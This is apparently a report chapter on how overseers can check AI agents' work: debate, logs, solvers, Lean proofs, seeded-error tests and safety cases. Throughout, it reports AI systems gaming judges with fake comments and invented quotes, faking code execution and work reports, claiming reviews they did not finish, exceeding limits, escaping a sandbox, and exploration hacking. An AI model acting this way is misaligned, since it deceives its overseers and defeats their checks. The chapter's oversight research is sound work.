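Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. Its effect later in training was more important. With the judge alone, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, so someone without an answer key could not have known when to stop training. With debate, her accuracy stayed near its peak.

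Alice's tactics in the ordinary version show how a first agent can change a second agent's behavior while the second agent's model and instructions stay the same. She learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or Bob, and did so in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete and in almost all of them by 60%. Over the course of training, the judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, its evaluation became more superficial, and it largely stopped checking. In the debate version, Alice did not develop these tricks, and the judge continued to reason through the solution step by step.

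Bob did not follow his instructions either. One version of his prompt told him to confirm correct solutions and criticize only faults that mattered. But he received more reward when Alice lost, so he learned to dispute almost everything, just as he did when the prompt told him to attack. Some of his objections concerned steps that Alice had skipped, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. In early trials without a word limit, he won nearly every debate by writing at length, because the judge preferred long answers. Limiting his critiques to 50 to 150 words prevented this but left him little room to explain a subtle error.

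When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting it to 50 words, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution. Giving Alice a rebuttal restored accuracy to nearly the level of debate with the standard judge, although her rebuttals relied on capital letters and accusations. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. They also cite a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues in which debate training raised the first agent's accuracy while the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious critiques.

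In the experiment, the researchers told the judge to decide whether Alice's final answer was correct and measured accuracy the same way, so a correct answer counted as a success even if the reasoning behind it was flawed. Kenton and colleagues note that this also makes the judge's task harder. Once Bob exposes a flaw in the reasoning, the judge may have to solve the problem itself to find out whether the answer is still correct.

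### From equilibrium to trained agents

The theorems about games and debate describe agents that have already found their best strategies, but they do not show that a training run has produced such agents. This gap is especially clear in prover-estimator debate, where the proof constructs a good enough Bob by repeatedly correcting his estimates against the true answers. The construction shows that such a Bob exists, but nobody can run it, because the true answers are what the debate is supposed to find, so training has to find him by other means.

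Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers can tell from Alice's average reward whether training has succeeded. This works only if Bob is about as good as the proof assumes, because Alice could earn the same reward for wrong answers against a weaker Bob. The judge must also behave as the theorem assumes. If Bob wins by writing at great length, that may well be his best strategy against the actual judge, but his success depends little on whether his critique is true.

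To look for signs that their agents had reached an equilibrium, Kenton and colleagues paired each version of Alice with slightly earlier and later versions of Bob, and vice versa. After about 40% of training, neither agent improved consistently against the other. This result is consistent with an equilibrium, but also with both agents having merely stopped learning, because the test included only strategies that training had already produced.

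A further experiment suggests that Bob had not reached the limit of his ability. He learned to classify solutions accurately when the researchers used the answer key to reward him for correct classifications, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for persuading the weaker judge of the correct verdict.

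## What logs, program execution and formal proof can confirm

To apply Zhang and colleagues' bound for fallible checkers, an operator needs a figure for how reliably the second agent carries out its checks. That figure cannot come from the agent's own account of its work, but the operator can look for evidence that the agent did not write. Software can log what the agents do, and programs, solvers and proof checkers can do some of the checking.

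### Logs of calls and replies

In the supplier example, a log from the software that runs the first agent's tools would show whether the agent queried the public register and what came back. It can also show exactly what the second agent received, including whether the system passed on only the final answer or cut the reasoning off halfway.

Logs give firmer evidence of failures than of compliance. If the protocol tells the second agent to open the register and the log contains no such call, the agent skipped that check. Even when the call is logged, the agent may have ignored the reply and accepted the first agent's reasoning because the recommendation looked sensible. Deciding whether step 4 follows from steps 1 to 3 requires no call, so a log of calls can't show whether the agent did it.

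The log must also come from the software, not the agent. Gritta and colleagues found o3-mini pretending to run code, and an agent that does this could also write a false record of having run it.

### Three verifiers that could not approve anything

Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) built Viva La Vida, a system that searches for proofs of open mathematical problems, and traced every model call in three runs that took 186 hours and cost $5,694. Their paper, *VIVA LA VIDA*, shows that a log can reveal a lot about a set of model verifiers, and that a failure can go unnoticed for a long time without one.

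The problem concerned codes for noisy channels. Alice must get a message to Bob by exchanging bits with him while an adversary erases part of what they send. Earlier researchers had built a code that survives the loss of 3/5 of all the bits, and had proved that no code survives the loss of 2/3. The exact limit is unknown, and most of the relevant mathematics does not yet exist in a form that a proof checker can read. The system therefore relied on models to judge its proofs:

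1. A prover model writes an attempt.
2. A coordinator decides whether the attempt claims to be complete, without judging whether it is correct.
3. If it does, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each review it, and all three must approve.
4. If a verifier returns an error or something the software cannot read, the system stores that as a non-approval.
5. An extractor takes lemmas, small results that may be useful later, from the attempts and the reviews, and a library stores them for later provers.

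Of 37 attempts, 12 were presented as complete and went to the verifiers. None got the unanimous approval that the system required. In 10 of the 12 cases, the Claude verifier had not given a mathematical judgment. Eight times the software found no readable output, and twice the service that runs the model returned an error. The system stored all ten as "approved: false", the same value it used for a rejection on the merits, so it could not have accepted those attempts however good they were. The runs finished normally, and nothing alerted the researchers to the failures.

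Each of the two rules behind this failure is cautious by itself. Counting an error as a rejection keeps unchecked proofs from getting through, and requiring unanimity reduces false acceptances. Together, they made the panel reject every proof whenever one member failed. A panel that rejects everything makes no false acceptances, so someone who watched only for bad proofs getting through would have thought it excellent.

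The failure probably changed no verdict in these runs, because the GPT verifier never malfunctioned and it rejected all 12 attempts. But a correct proof would also have received a stored "false" from the Claude verifier, and the researchers could not have distinguished that result from a real unanimous rejection by looking at the verdicts. Xu and colleagues suspect that the software failed to parse long responses, but they have not found the cause.

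#### Approvals that another verifier blocked

The Gemini verifier approved three attempts that the GPT verifier rejected. All three attempts claimed that the limit is exactly 2/3, and Gemini's review of one included the phrase "elegantly resolves the open problem". A system with Gemini as its only verifier would have announced a solution three times. Since the Claude verifier gave a real review in only two of the 12 cases, at least one of these three attempts must have received no real objection except GPT's.

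Xu and colleagues conclude that using different models provided important protection, but their evidence is thin. No expert has judged the three attempts, and they did not ask Gemini to review the attempts again, so a second review by the same model might have raised the same objections. The studies of correlated verifiers also show that different models share many errors.

#### Refutations stored as results

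Of the 93 lemmas the library gained during the runs, 24 came from reviews, all of attempts that the panel had rejected. The extractor kept only statements that its source both stated and proved. This rule is sensible for proofs, but a critic often derives something only to show that an argument fails. One stored lemma reads, in part, "gives p = 4/9, not 5/8". It corrects the arithmetic in a failed proof, but in the library it appears to later provers as an established fact about the problem.

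The library returned 1,469 answers to later provers, and 174 of those answers cited at least one lemma from a review. Xu and colleagues did not test whether this harmed the later attempts, and a lemma from a review may be true. There was no better reason to trust the other 69 lemmas, which came from attempts that no panel had approved.

The traces also showed that a limit on the provers did not always hold. A prover was allowed to start helper provers, which could start their own, down to a depth of 5. GPT stayed within the limit when used as the prover, but Claude reached a depth of 8 and Gemini 108.

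Twelve verification events on one problem are too few to estimate how often any of these failures occurs, and other panels should not be expected to fail 83% of the time. But the case shows that a panel can become unable to accept anything while its verdicts still look normal, and that someone can discover this by reading the raw outputs. Xu and colleagues suggest that systems should record errors separately from rejections and report the errors immediately.

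They match their verifier finding to two categories in MAST, a 2025 taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems by Cemri and colleagues. The categories are "no or incomplete verification", which fits the ten missing reviews, and "incorrect verification", which fits Gemini's three approvals if they were mistaken. Claude's missing reviews are not enough to place it in MAST's separate category for agents that disobey their assigned role, because Claude may have written good reviews that the software could not read.

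### Running a program

When the first agent's answer is a program, running it can settle a dispute between the agents. Elasky and colleagues' judge approved a program that printed 4 instead of 1 for n = 0, an error that a single run on that input would have exposed. The operator could run the program without either agent, so nobody would have to trust the second agent's account of the result.

Running the program shows only what it prints, and someone still has to know that the correct output is 1. If the second agent writes the tests and misreads the problem, it may list 4 as the expected output, and the program will pass by printing the wrong answer.

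Passing tests also doesn't show that a program works on untested inputs. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, explain this by the logical form of the claim. One failing input proves that a program can fail, but the claim that it never fails covers every input, so no finite list of passed tests proves it unless the list is known to be complete. They apply this to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, but the agents combined weaknesses that no test had covered.

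A proof can cover every input without testing each one. It might show that a property holds when the program starts, that every step preserves it, and that failure is impossible while it holds. To write such a proof, the designer needs a formal definition of failure.

### Translating a step for a solver

An SMT solver is a program that takes a list of formal constraints and searches for values that satisfy all of them. The widely used solver Z3 returns "sat" if such values exist, "unsat" if there can be none, and "unknown" if it cannot decide. It can check the step "so there are 30 seniors" in the club problem as follows, with s for seniors and j for juniors:

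1. Give the solver the facts s + j = 90 and j = 2s. It returns "sat", so the facts are consistent.
2. Add the opposite of the conclusion, s ≠ 30. It returns "unsat", so the facts force s to be 30.

Both parts are necessary. If someone had also entered s = 45 as a fact, the facts would contradict each other, and step 2 would return "unsat" for any conclusion, including that there are seven seniors.

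But Z3 receives only the constraints, not the English problem. If a model mistranslates "twice as many juniors as seniors" as s = 2j instead of j = 2s, and the resulting constraints force s to be 60, Z3 will correctly confirm that 60 follows from them. Z3 checks whether each step follows, but whether the constraints match the problem still depends on the model that wrote them.

In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this translation better. Their models write a program for Z3, read its output, repair the program if necessary, and repeat this until they answer. For training, the researchers kept attempts that reached the right answer using at least one program that ran, was not trivial and used the facts in the problem. They tested the models on 7,254 problems from 37 benchmarks, with four attempts at each problem.

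| Model size | Right answers per attempt, before | Right answers per attempt, after | All four attempts right, before | All four attempts right, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 85.6% | 97.0% | 64.1% | 91.7% |
| 9 billion | 94.8% | 97.7% | 85.8% | 93.4% |
| 27 billion | 99.1% | 99.5% | 97.7% | 98.6% |

The smallest model also needed fewer calls to Z3, an average of 2.52 instead of 4.10. All the accuracies measure whether final answers match a key, so they do not show how many of the programs represented the problem correctly. Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that a solver can return a valid result for the wrong problem, so they scored program quality separately. Their measure of "grounding", for example, estimates how much of the problem appears in the program, but a program can mention every fact in the club problem and still reverse the ratio.

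#### Claims about code

Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, applied a similar method to explanations of computer code. One agent answers a question about the code in ordinary language. A language model then turns the explanation into formal claims, and a logic program checks them. For the explanation to be correct, two things must hold:

- the code must make the agent's claims true;
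- the claims must satisfy the condition that the question asks about.

Sistla and colleagues checked only the second and left the first to future work. Their method validated the agent's reasoning on 13 of 20 bugs in which a program used a variable before giving it a value. The agent misjudged eight of 20 questions about whether two pieces of code were equivalent, and the method caught six of those errors.

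The lack of a check on the model's translation is a serious gap. In the demonstration program, a variable d has the value 2 and is passed to a function that should receive only zeros. If the model recorded d as zero, the logic program would not detect the error. Agents do make mistakes of this kind. One agent assumed that two functions, has_value and IsEmpty, were exact opposites because of their names, and it still reasoned incorrectly after the researchers gave it the functions' definitions.

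### Proofs that Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small part of the program, checks every step of a proof against fixed rules. *Ax-Prover* (Breen, Del Tredici et al., 2026) describes a system of agents built around Lean. The first agent, the Prover, receives a theorem written in Lean with the word "sorry" in place of a proof. It sketches an argument in English, turns each step into a Lean statement, and replaces each "sorry" with a proof. The second agent, the Verifier, then compiles the file and accepts it only if Lean reports no errors and no "sorry" or equivalent placeholder remains.

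The Prover can use the same compiler, but Breen and colleagues keep a separate Verifier because the Prover sometimes runs out of steps or stops early with errors left in the file. Like the Prover, the Verifier is a language model, so it could in principle misreport the compiler's output. But anyone can compile the file again, so operators don't need to know whether the Verifier followed its protocol. Few other second agents do work that an operator can check this easily.

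Recompiling confirms that the file proves the theorem it states. But the Prover can edit that file, and if it weakened the theorem or added a convenient axiom, the file might still compile without errors or placeholders. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) proposed that one party write the theorem, an untrusted agent supply a proof, and a tool confirm that the agent proved the same statement. This stops the Prover from changing the theorem, but it requires someone trustworthy to write it.

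Models already write some of these formal statements. Epoch AI, a research organization, took 50 of the Lean statements for a benchmark of 68 mathematical problems from an existing collection and had AI write the other 18. Its staff reviewed them but warned that they are not Lean experts and that there may be errors. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented arguments that a model had found and then translated into Lean. If a model misinterprets a problem, the same error can appear in both the argument and the formal statement, and Lean will accept the result.

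Translating an informal argument into a formal proof can also expose errors. A cryptography researcher used Ax-Prover to formalize an argument about a property of matrices. The work took two days on a laptop and revealed a subtle gap in the informal version.

#### Errors in the checker

The kernel is a program and can contain bugs. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published what appeared to be a complete Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers, produced with help from AI. According to a Lean developer's account quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the proof exploited a bug in the kernel, and the developers released a fix an hour after it was reported to them on July 28.

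According to release notes from Lean (2026), the bug allowed a malicious program to get any theorem accepted, true or false. An independent checker, nanoda, did not have this bug but had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. In September, further release notes from Lean (2026) described three more ways to prove a contradiction, which an OpenAI researcher had found using the company's internal models. Nanoda also accepted one of those false proofs.

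Lean's developers have fixed all these bugs, and only deliberately constructed input triggers the three from September. A mathematician's ordinary proof is very unlikely to trigger any of them. But a first agent that earns a reward whenever Lean accepts its proof has an incentive to look for such bugs, so anyone training such an agent should not assume that every proof the kernel accepts is valid.

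According to Kang and Kim, even after a proof checker accepts a proof, people still have to trust that the checker works correctly, that the logical theory behind it is consistent, and that the formal definitions mean what they think they mean. If the theorem concerns a real system, such as a test environment for agents, the formal description must also match that system. Most mathematicians take the first two assumptions for granted, but a person has to check the third by reading the definitions, because the proof checker cannot.

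### OpenAI's October 2026 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, produced by an unreleased model and arranged in 372 groups of related results. About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs might contain errors.

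OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated a central argument in one and a construction on which the other two depended. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI with finding the sign error, while Infobae's report from late November credits outside experts.

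Proof checkers are good at catching this kind of mistake. Lean rejects a step that works only with the wrong sign, but a human or model reader may miss the error, and other manuscripts may then build on it. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the manuscripts without a Lean proof, which are the majority. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal proof.

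A Lean proof reduces what a reader has to check but doesn't eliminate it. Kang and Kim note that OpenAI's catalog of formal proofs lists its own review status as "unchecked". The catalog includes a result about the Riemann zeta function, a central object in number theory. Lean can confirm that the formal statement follows from the definitions in its library, but a number theorist has to confirm that it is the statement the manuscript announces.

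An earlier OpenAI result shows that a formal proof may not match the written proof that accompanies it. In September the company announced a solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model took about 88 hours to develop the solution, and formalization and verification took another 17. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge then compared the formal proof, written in Lean, with the accompanying paper and found that they did not correspond. Hansen believes the Lean code does solve the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two different proofs.

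If both of them are right, the theorem is true, but Lean has not checked the steps written in the paper, which readers rely on to learn why the theorem is true. The same can happen in any two-agent system that formalizes an answer and shows the user a separate explanation in English.

### Who decides what to check

In all these cases, the verdict covers only the statement that the checker received. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) bases a classification on this limit, called Verification Autonomy Levels, which sorts checks by what a pass guarantees and by the source of the specification, meaning the condition that the check tests. The classification is one author's proposal, not an established standard.

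| Level | Source of the specification | What a pass guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | A language model's own declaration | Nothing |
| L1 | Fixed rules taken from the problem or code | The work matches the rules |
| L2 | An independent source of truth, such as a known answer or a measurement | The proposed answers are correct |
| L3 | A property in a form that a program can fully decide | No answer is missing, for that property |
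| L4 | A proof system for a whole domain | Nothing is missing within that domain |
| L5 | A check of any property at all | Impossible to achieve |

L3 differs from L2 by requiring what Yin calls completeness, which here means that no answer is missing, not that the checker accepts every valid proof. In one of Yin's experiments, a problem had two solutions, a = 0 and a = 2, but the system proposed only a = 2. An L2 check substituted 2 into the problem, found that it worked, and passed the answer. An L3 check computed the full set of solutions and found that 0 was missing.

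Yin claims that the source of the specification determines what a verdict can guarantee. The solver examples support this. Z3 is equally reliable given j = 2s or s = 2j, but only one of the resulting verdicts applies to the club. In Yin's own system, the mathematical verifier passed all 42 of its calibration tests, but in use the language model sometimes gave it the wrong subproblem to check.

The classification rules fit the claim less well. They first classify a check by whether passing it is meant to show that nothing is missing, and over what domain. They use the source of the specification only to separate the levels below L3. The same equation solver counts as L3 when it lists all the solutions and as L2 when it tests one, although the source of its specification is the same. More accurately, the source limits what a check can guarantee, and how someone uses the check determines how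 much of that guarantee they get.

Who wrote a specification also matters less than the evidence that it is right. AI wrote 18 of Epoch's Lean statements. If a Lean expert compared them with the original problems and found them correct, a proof of one would be worth as much as a proof of a human-written statement. People can also write bad specifications, and Yin accepts that the levels do not show whether a specification is the right one.

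The levels also don't predict how well a check works. Yin tested NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA software that uses a language model to screen another model's inputs and outputs. Both checks are L0, but the input check stopped both kinds of attack in all 30 runs of each, while the output check stopped none. In another test, a language model alone solved all 20 mathematics problems in each of three runs, while Yin's full system of decomposition and verification solved 16, 15 and 13.

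Raters also agree only to a limited extent on the levels themselves. When AI raters applied the refined rules to about 50 checking methods, their agreement with one another was 0.77 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Each AI rater's agreement with Yin was only 0.43 to 0.55. No independent human raters have applied the rules.

The classification is most useful when applied to one claim at a time. If a model writes a theorem and Lean accepts the proof, the check is L4 for the claim "this theorem has a proof" and L0 for the claim "this answers the user's question". If a system reports both claims as "verified", the reader can't tell that the second is only L0.

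### Proving which model ran

If an operator pays another company to run the second agent, that company might run a smaller model to save money. Two techniques address this risk.

The first method uses special hardware. A processor computes a short fingerprint of the software and model it has loaded, then signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The operator compares the signed fingerprint with the one published for the promised model. If the signature also covers the input and output, the operator knows which chain the model read. This adds little computation, but the operator has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has broken into the chip.

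The second technique relies on a cryptographic proof instead of trust in the chip. The company publishes a commitment to the model's parameters, a kind of sealed value that it cannot later change. With each verdict, it supplies a proof that those parameters, applied to that input, produce that output. Some versions do this without revealing the parameters. This technique needs much more computation than the first, because proving the enormous number of arithmetic operations in a run takes far more computation than the run itself.

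With a proof of this kind, the soundness of the classical theory does apply to a language model, so a company that ran a different model would have only a tiny chance of producing a valid proof. But the proof shows only that this model produced this verdict from this input, not how the model reached the verdict. A company could also run the right model several times and submit only the verdict it preferred, unless the protocol fixed the random choices in advance or required a record of every run.

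If the second agent solves the problem again and compares answers instead of checking the first agent's reasoning, the proof will show that the right model did that computation, but not that it was a shortcut. In the VAIR dataset, o1 gave full marks to some flawed solutions, and each of those marks could have come with a valid proof.

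## Measuring adherence and arguing that the check can be relied on

An operator who knows which model ran still has to find out whether it checks anything. The most direct test is to give the second agent reasoning chains in which the operator has planted faults, known as seeded errors. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026), which examines arguments about software vulnerabilities, uses seeded errors because real reasoning isn't labeled to show where it goes wrong.

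### Building a test for the second agent

A test might go like this:

1. Collect chains that experts have found valid, on problems like those the system will handle.
2. Make flawed copies, each with one fault of a known kind, such as a missing step, a contradiction, an invented fact or a wrong calculation.
3. Keep the final answer correct in many of the flawed copies, so that an agent that only compares answers will pass them.
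4. Add valid chains that take an unusual route, such as the algebra that starts by doubling both sides.
5. Run the second agent with the prompt, tools and settings it will have in use, and don't tell it that this is a test.
6. Score the verdict, the step that the agent names and the reason it gives.

The operator should report the detection rate for each kind of fault separately. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), model verifiers caught 70% to 94% of planted contradictions but only 30% to 68% of omissions, so a test consisting mostly of contradictions would produce a misleadingly high average. Faults should also vary in subtlety. *AgentSynth* (2025), which tests a verifier of computer tasks, includes near misses, such as a file saved under an almost correct name. It also includes harmless changes, such as a resized window, which the verifier should ignore.

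The location a checker gives for an error needs careful scoring. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) warns that the first step a checker rejects may be where the error shows, not where it began. Suppose a chain for the club problem has s = 2j at step 1 and reaches 60 seniors at step 3. An agent that objects only at step 3, because the club should have more juniors than seniors, has noticed a real consequence of the error but missed its source. It deserves more credit than one that names step 1 for an invented reason.

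The seeded errors need testing too. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) planted defects in collections of files. They confirmed that a model could find each defect when it saw only the relevant files, and that it stopped reporting the defect once they removed it.

### What 300 caught errors show

Suppose the second agent catches all 300 seeded errors in a test. Its true miss rate, p, could still be above zero. If the errors are independent draws from one source, the chance of catching all of them is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

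(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

If the checker misses none of the n errors in a test, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is approximately 3/n. With 300 errors, that bound is about 1%, and one miss would raise it to about 1.6%.

The 1% bound applies to the mixture of errors as a whole. If the test has 60 errors of each of five kinds, the bound for any one kind is 4.9%. For all five bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, each has to be 7.4%. Near-copies also weaken the result. If the 300 errors are 30 faults in ten wordings each, and the agent treats all ten wordings alike, the test has only 30 independent errors and the bound is 9.5%.

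The bound also doesn't cover kinds of faults that the operator didn't think to plant. Suppose these make up 10% of the first agent's real faults, and the second agent misses 60% of them. Even if it misses only 1% of the rest, its overall miss rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 60% = 6.9%.

An agent could get a perfect score on flawed chains by rejecting everything, so the test needs valid chains too. If the agent accepts 80% of valid chains and 1% of flawed ones, its acceptance multiplies the odds that a chain is valid by 80. If it accepts 6.9% of flawed chains, that factor falls to about 12.

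### Checking whether a reviewer opened the files

Seeded errors show what an agent missed but not whether it looked. Smyth and colleagues combined seeded errors with a record of what each agent had read. They gave 12 models five review tasks, including vetting a collection of mathematical proofs before sign-off. All the files fitted in each model's memory. They counted a file as opened if the agent's tool output contained at least one line found only in that file. Another model then compared the agent's report with the list of opened files.

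| What the agent did and reported | Share of 1,140 runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files unopened and didn't mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

In more than half of all runs, the reviewer skipped files and left the user with a false impression. Agents that claimed a complete review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened everything. Part of that difference may come from the tasks, which varied in both coverage and defect difficulty. In a more direct comparison, agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had received all the necessary lines, and 1.8% otherwise.

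Delegating work to other agents improved coverage but not disclosure. When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to delegate, the models more often opened every file, but they did not disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete.

These rates shouldn't be generalized, because the researchers designed the tasks mostly by testing them on Claude Opus, and made the collections large and interconnected because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior. The method is also of little use when the whole chain is already in the second agent's prompt, since all the steps have then "reached" the agent whether or not it checks them.

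### Testing the first agent against the record

The corresponding test for the first agent compares its report of what it did with the records. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, did this for 435 reports from real programming sessions. They call a claim unfaithful if the records contradict it or don't support it. This is a narrower question than whether written reasoning reflects what produced an answer. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of the reports.

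Few of the examples involve pure invention. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository. A separate collection contains 339 claims that agents conceded were wrong or unsupported after a user objected. Of these, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved.

Yang and colleagues also built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that checks a report claim by claim, using their list of common discrepancies. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the same model was given the same records and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The improvement suggests that a detailed protocol matters, although the results were scored against the researchers' own labels, which one author assigned and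 another verified.

A test that only checks whether reported actions took place will miss anything the report leaves out. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) studied 5,115 sessions and found that reports mentioned on average 9.4% of the actions that agents had taken. Much of this omission is just summarizing, since a typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims. Even so, the operator should also start from the protocol and look for each required action in the record. In the supplier example, the operator would check that the reported court search took place and, separately, that the agent opened every annual report it was supposed to read. Claims about outcomes, such as "all tests pass", are the hardest to confirm from a list of actions, so the operator often has to run the tests again.

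### Why good test results may not carry over

Planted errors may be easier or harder to catch than those the first agent makes itself. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) shows that planted errors can resemble real ones on a narrow task, multiplication. In 70% of one model's reasoning chains and 30% of another's, the paper's error generator assigned a probability above 15% to the exact mistake the model had made. Such a close match is unlikely in research mathematics, where there are far more ways to go wrong.

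One precaution is to have a different model plant a second set of errors, as *InFi-Check* (2026) does for fact-checking. Another is to collect real mistakes, but these can be scarce. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) could use only 31 when it compared two ways of presenting an agent's planned steps to a verifier. The verifier caught 9.7 percentage points more of these errors with one presentation than with the other, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 3.2 points fewer to 25.8 points more, so the test neither confirmed nor contradicted the results from planted errors.

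Agreement between the *AgentSynth* verifier and human judges fell only slightly as tasks got harder. In the deliberation experiments, however, Claude Haiku's approval was a useful sign on one science test but may have been misleading on a harder exam. An operator who measures the miss rate on moderately difficult problems can't assume it holds on the hardest ones.

A test result applies only to the pair of agents tested. Updating either agent calls for a new test, because a new version of the first may make different mistakes and a new version of the second may check differently. Training the first agent further against the second agent's verdicts also calls for a new test.

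An agent might check the reasoning carefully when it suspects a test and only compare answers the rest of the time. It would then catch all 300 seeded errors but still miss most of the corresponding faults in ordinary work. Mixing seeded chains into real work makes the tests harder to recognize, provided their style doesn't give them away. Smyth and colleagues used neutral prompts for this reason. They note that if models overclaim more when they believe nobody is watching, the measured rates of overclaiming are too low.

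Tests with deliberately dishonest agents have a similar weakness. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, point out that researchers running such tests tell a model to lie and assume that it lies about as well as a model that does so for its own reasons. The tests can also only use models that already exist.

### Safety cases

No single test can establish that the check is reliable, so an operator has to combine several kinds of evidence and explain what each contributes. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and the car industry do this with a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. They break the main claim into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence, such as a proof or a test result. They should also list defeaters, which are possible facts that would undermine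 the argument, and explain what they have done about each one.

A claim that the check can be relied on should specify the setting in which it will be used. A second agent with a 2% miss rate might be adequate for screening homework solutions but unacceptable for approving changes to a hospital's software.

#### A sketch based on debate

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, worked out what such an argument might look like for an AI system that people can't easily supervise. In their hypothetical case, a company trains a slightly superhuman agent through prover-estimator debate and uses it for AI research. The company worries that the agent might sabotage the work, for example by faking results. The agent runs in an offline datacenter for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a paper, and then the company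 resets the datacenter.

The argument has four main claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, so neither debater could do much better with a different policy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system is wrong in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Because training continues during use, the error rate never rises past a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. A system with error rate ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

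As evidence for the first claim, a developer can observe that further training brings little improvement. But this shows only that the debaters' strategies have stabilized, which could be due to exploration hacking, where a model avoids trying a high-reward strategy so that training never reinforces it. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument, to keep people from learning about it.

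Buhl and colleagues therefore require an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the models have not passed up substantial reward from strategies they never tried. They say that nobody yet knows how to obtain a robust one and call this "a major gap in our current sketch". One of their ideas is to hold Alice's policy fixed and train Bob further against her. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she wasn't exploration hacking.

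The second claim depends on the theory of debate, on human judges without large systematic biases, and on arguments stable enough to survive small errors. Buhl and colleagues left the evidence for stability blank because they weren't sure how to support that assumption.

The third and fourth claims depend on the cost of mistakes. Let ρ be the most harm that one decision can do, k the number of decisions between updates to the model, and T the total number of decisions. The total loss is then at most on the order of ρk√T + ρε′T. Dividing by T gives the loss per decision:

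ρk/√T + ρε′

The first term shrinks as the system keeps learning, but the second does not. The setting has to tolerate it indefinitely.

To support the fourth claim, the developer estimates how many bad actions sabotage would take and how many the agent could get away with. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, has an error rate of 1%, and needs 50 bad actions to sabotage a project. It makes ten errors per run on average, and if they occur independently, it will practically never reach 50. But an agent that chose when to err could make 50 in one run and none in the next four, with the same average. Buhl and colleagues assume that errors may be malicious, so an average error rate isn't enough for their argument. It needs a limit that holds within each run, and runs that are isolated from each other.

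#### Reasons for optimism, and the restriction to low stakes

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". They are still hopeful, for several reasons. An exploration guarantee is a fairly well-defined goal, whereas "scheming" is hard to define, let alone rule out. Prover-estimator debate looked likely to avoid arguments whose flaws neither side can find. That protocol returns no answer when an argument is unstable, which makes it less useful but not unsafe. A developer could also combine this argument with independent ones, such as tests of the system's behavior, so that none of them has to be perfect.

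Buhl and colleagues restrict the sketch to settings where a few errors do little damage. With higher stakes, the fourth claim fails by definition, and the third fails because a single bad action may do its harm before further training can correct the system. They think the restricted case is still worth having, since early systems might do low-stakes research that makes later, more dangerous systems safer.

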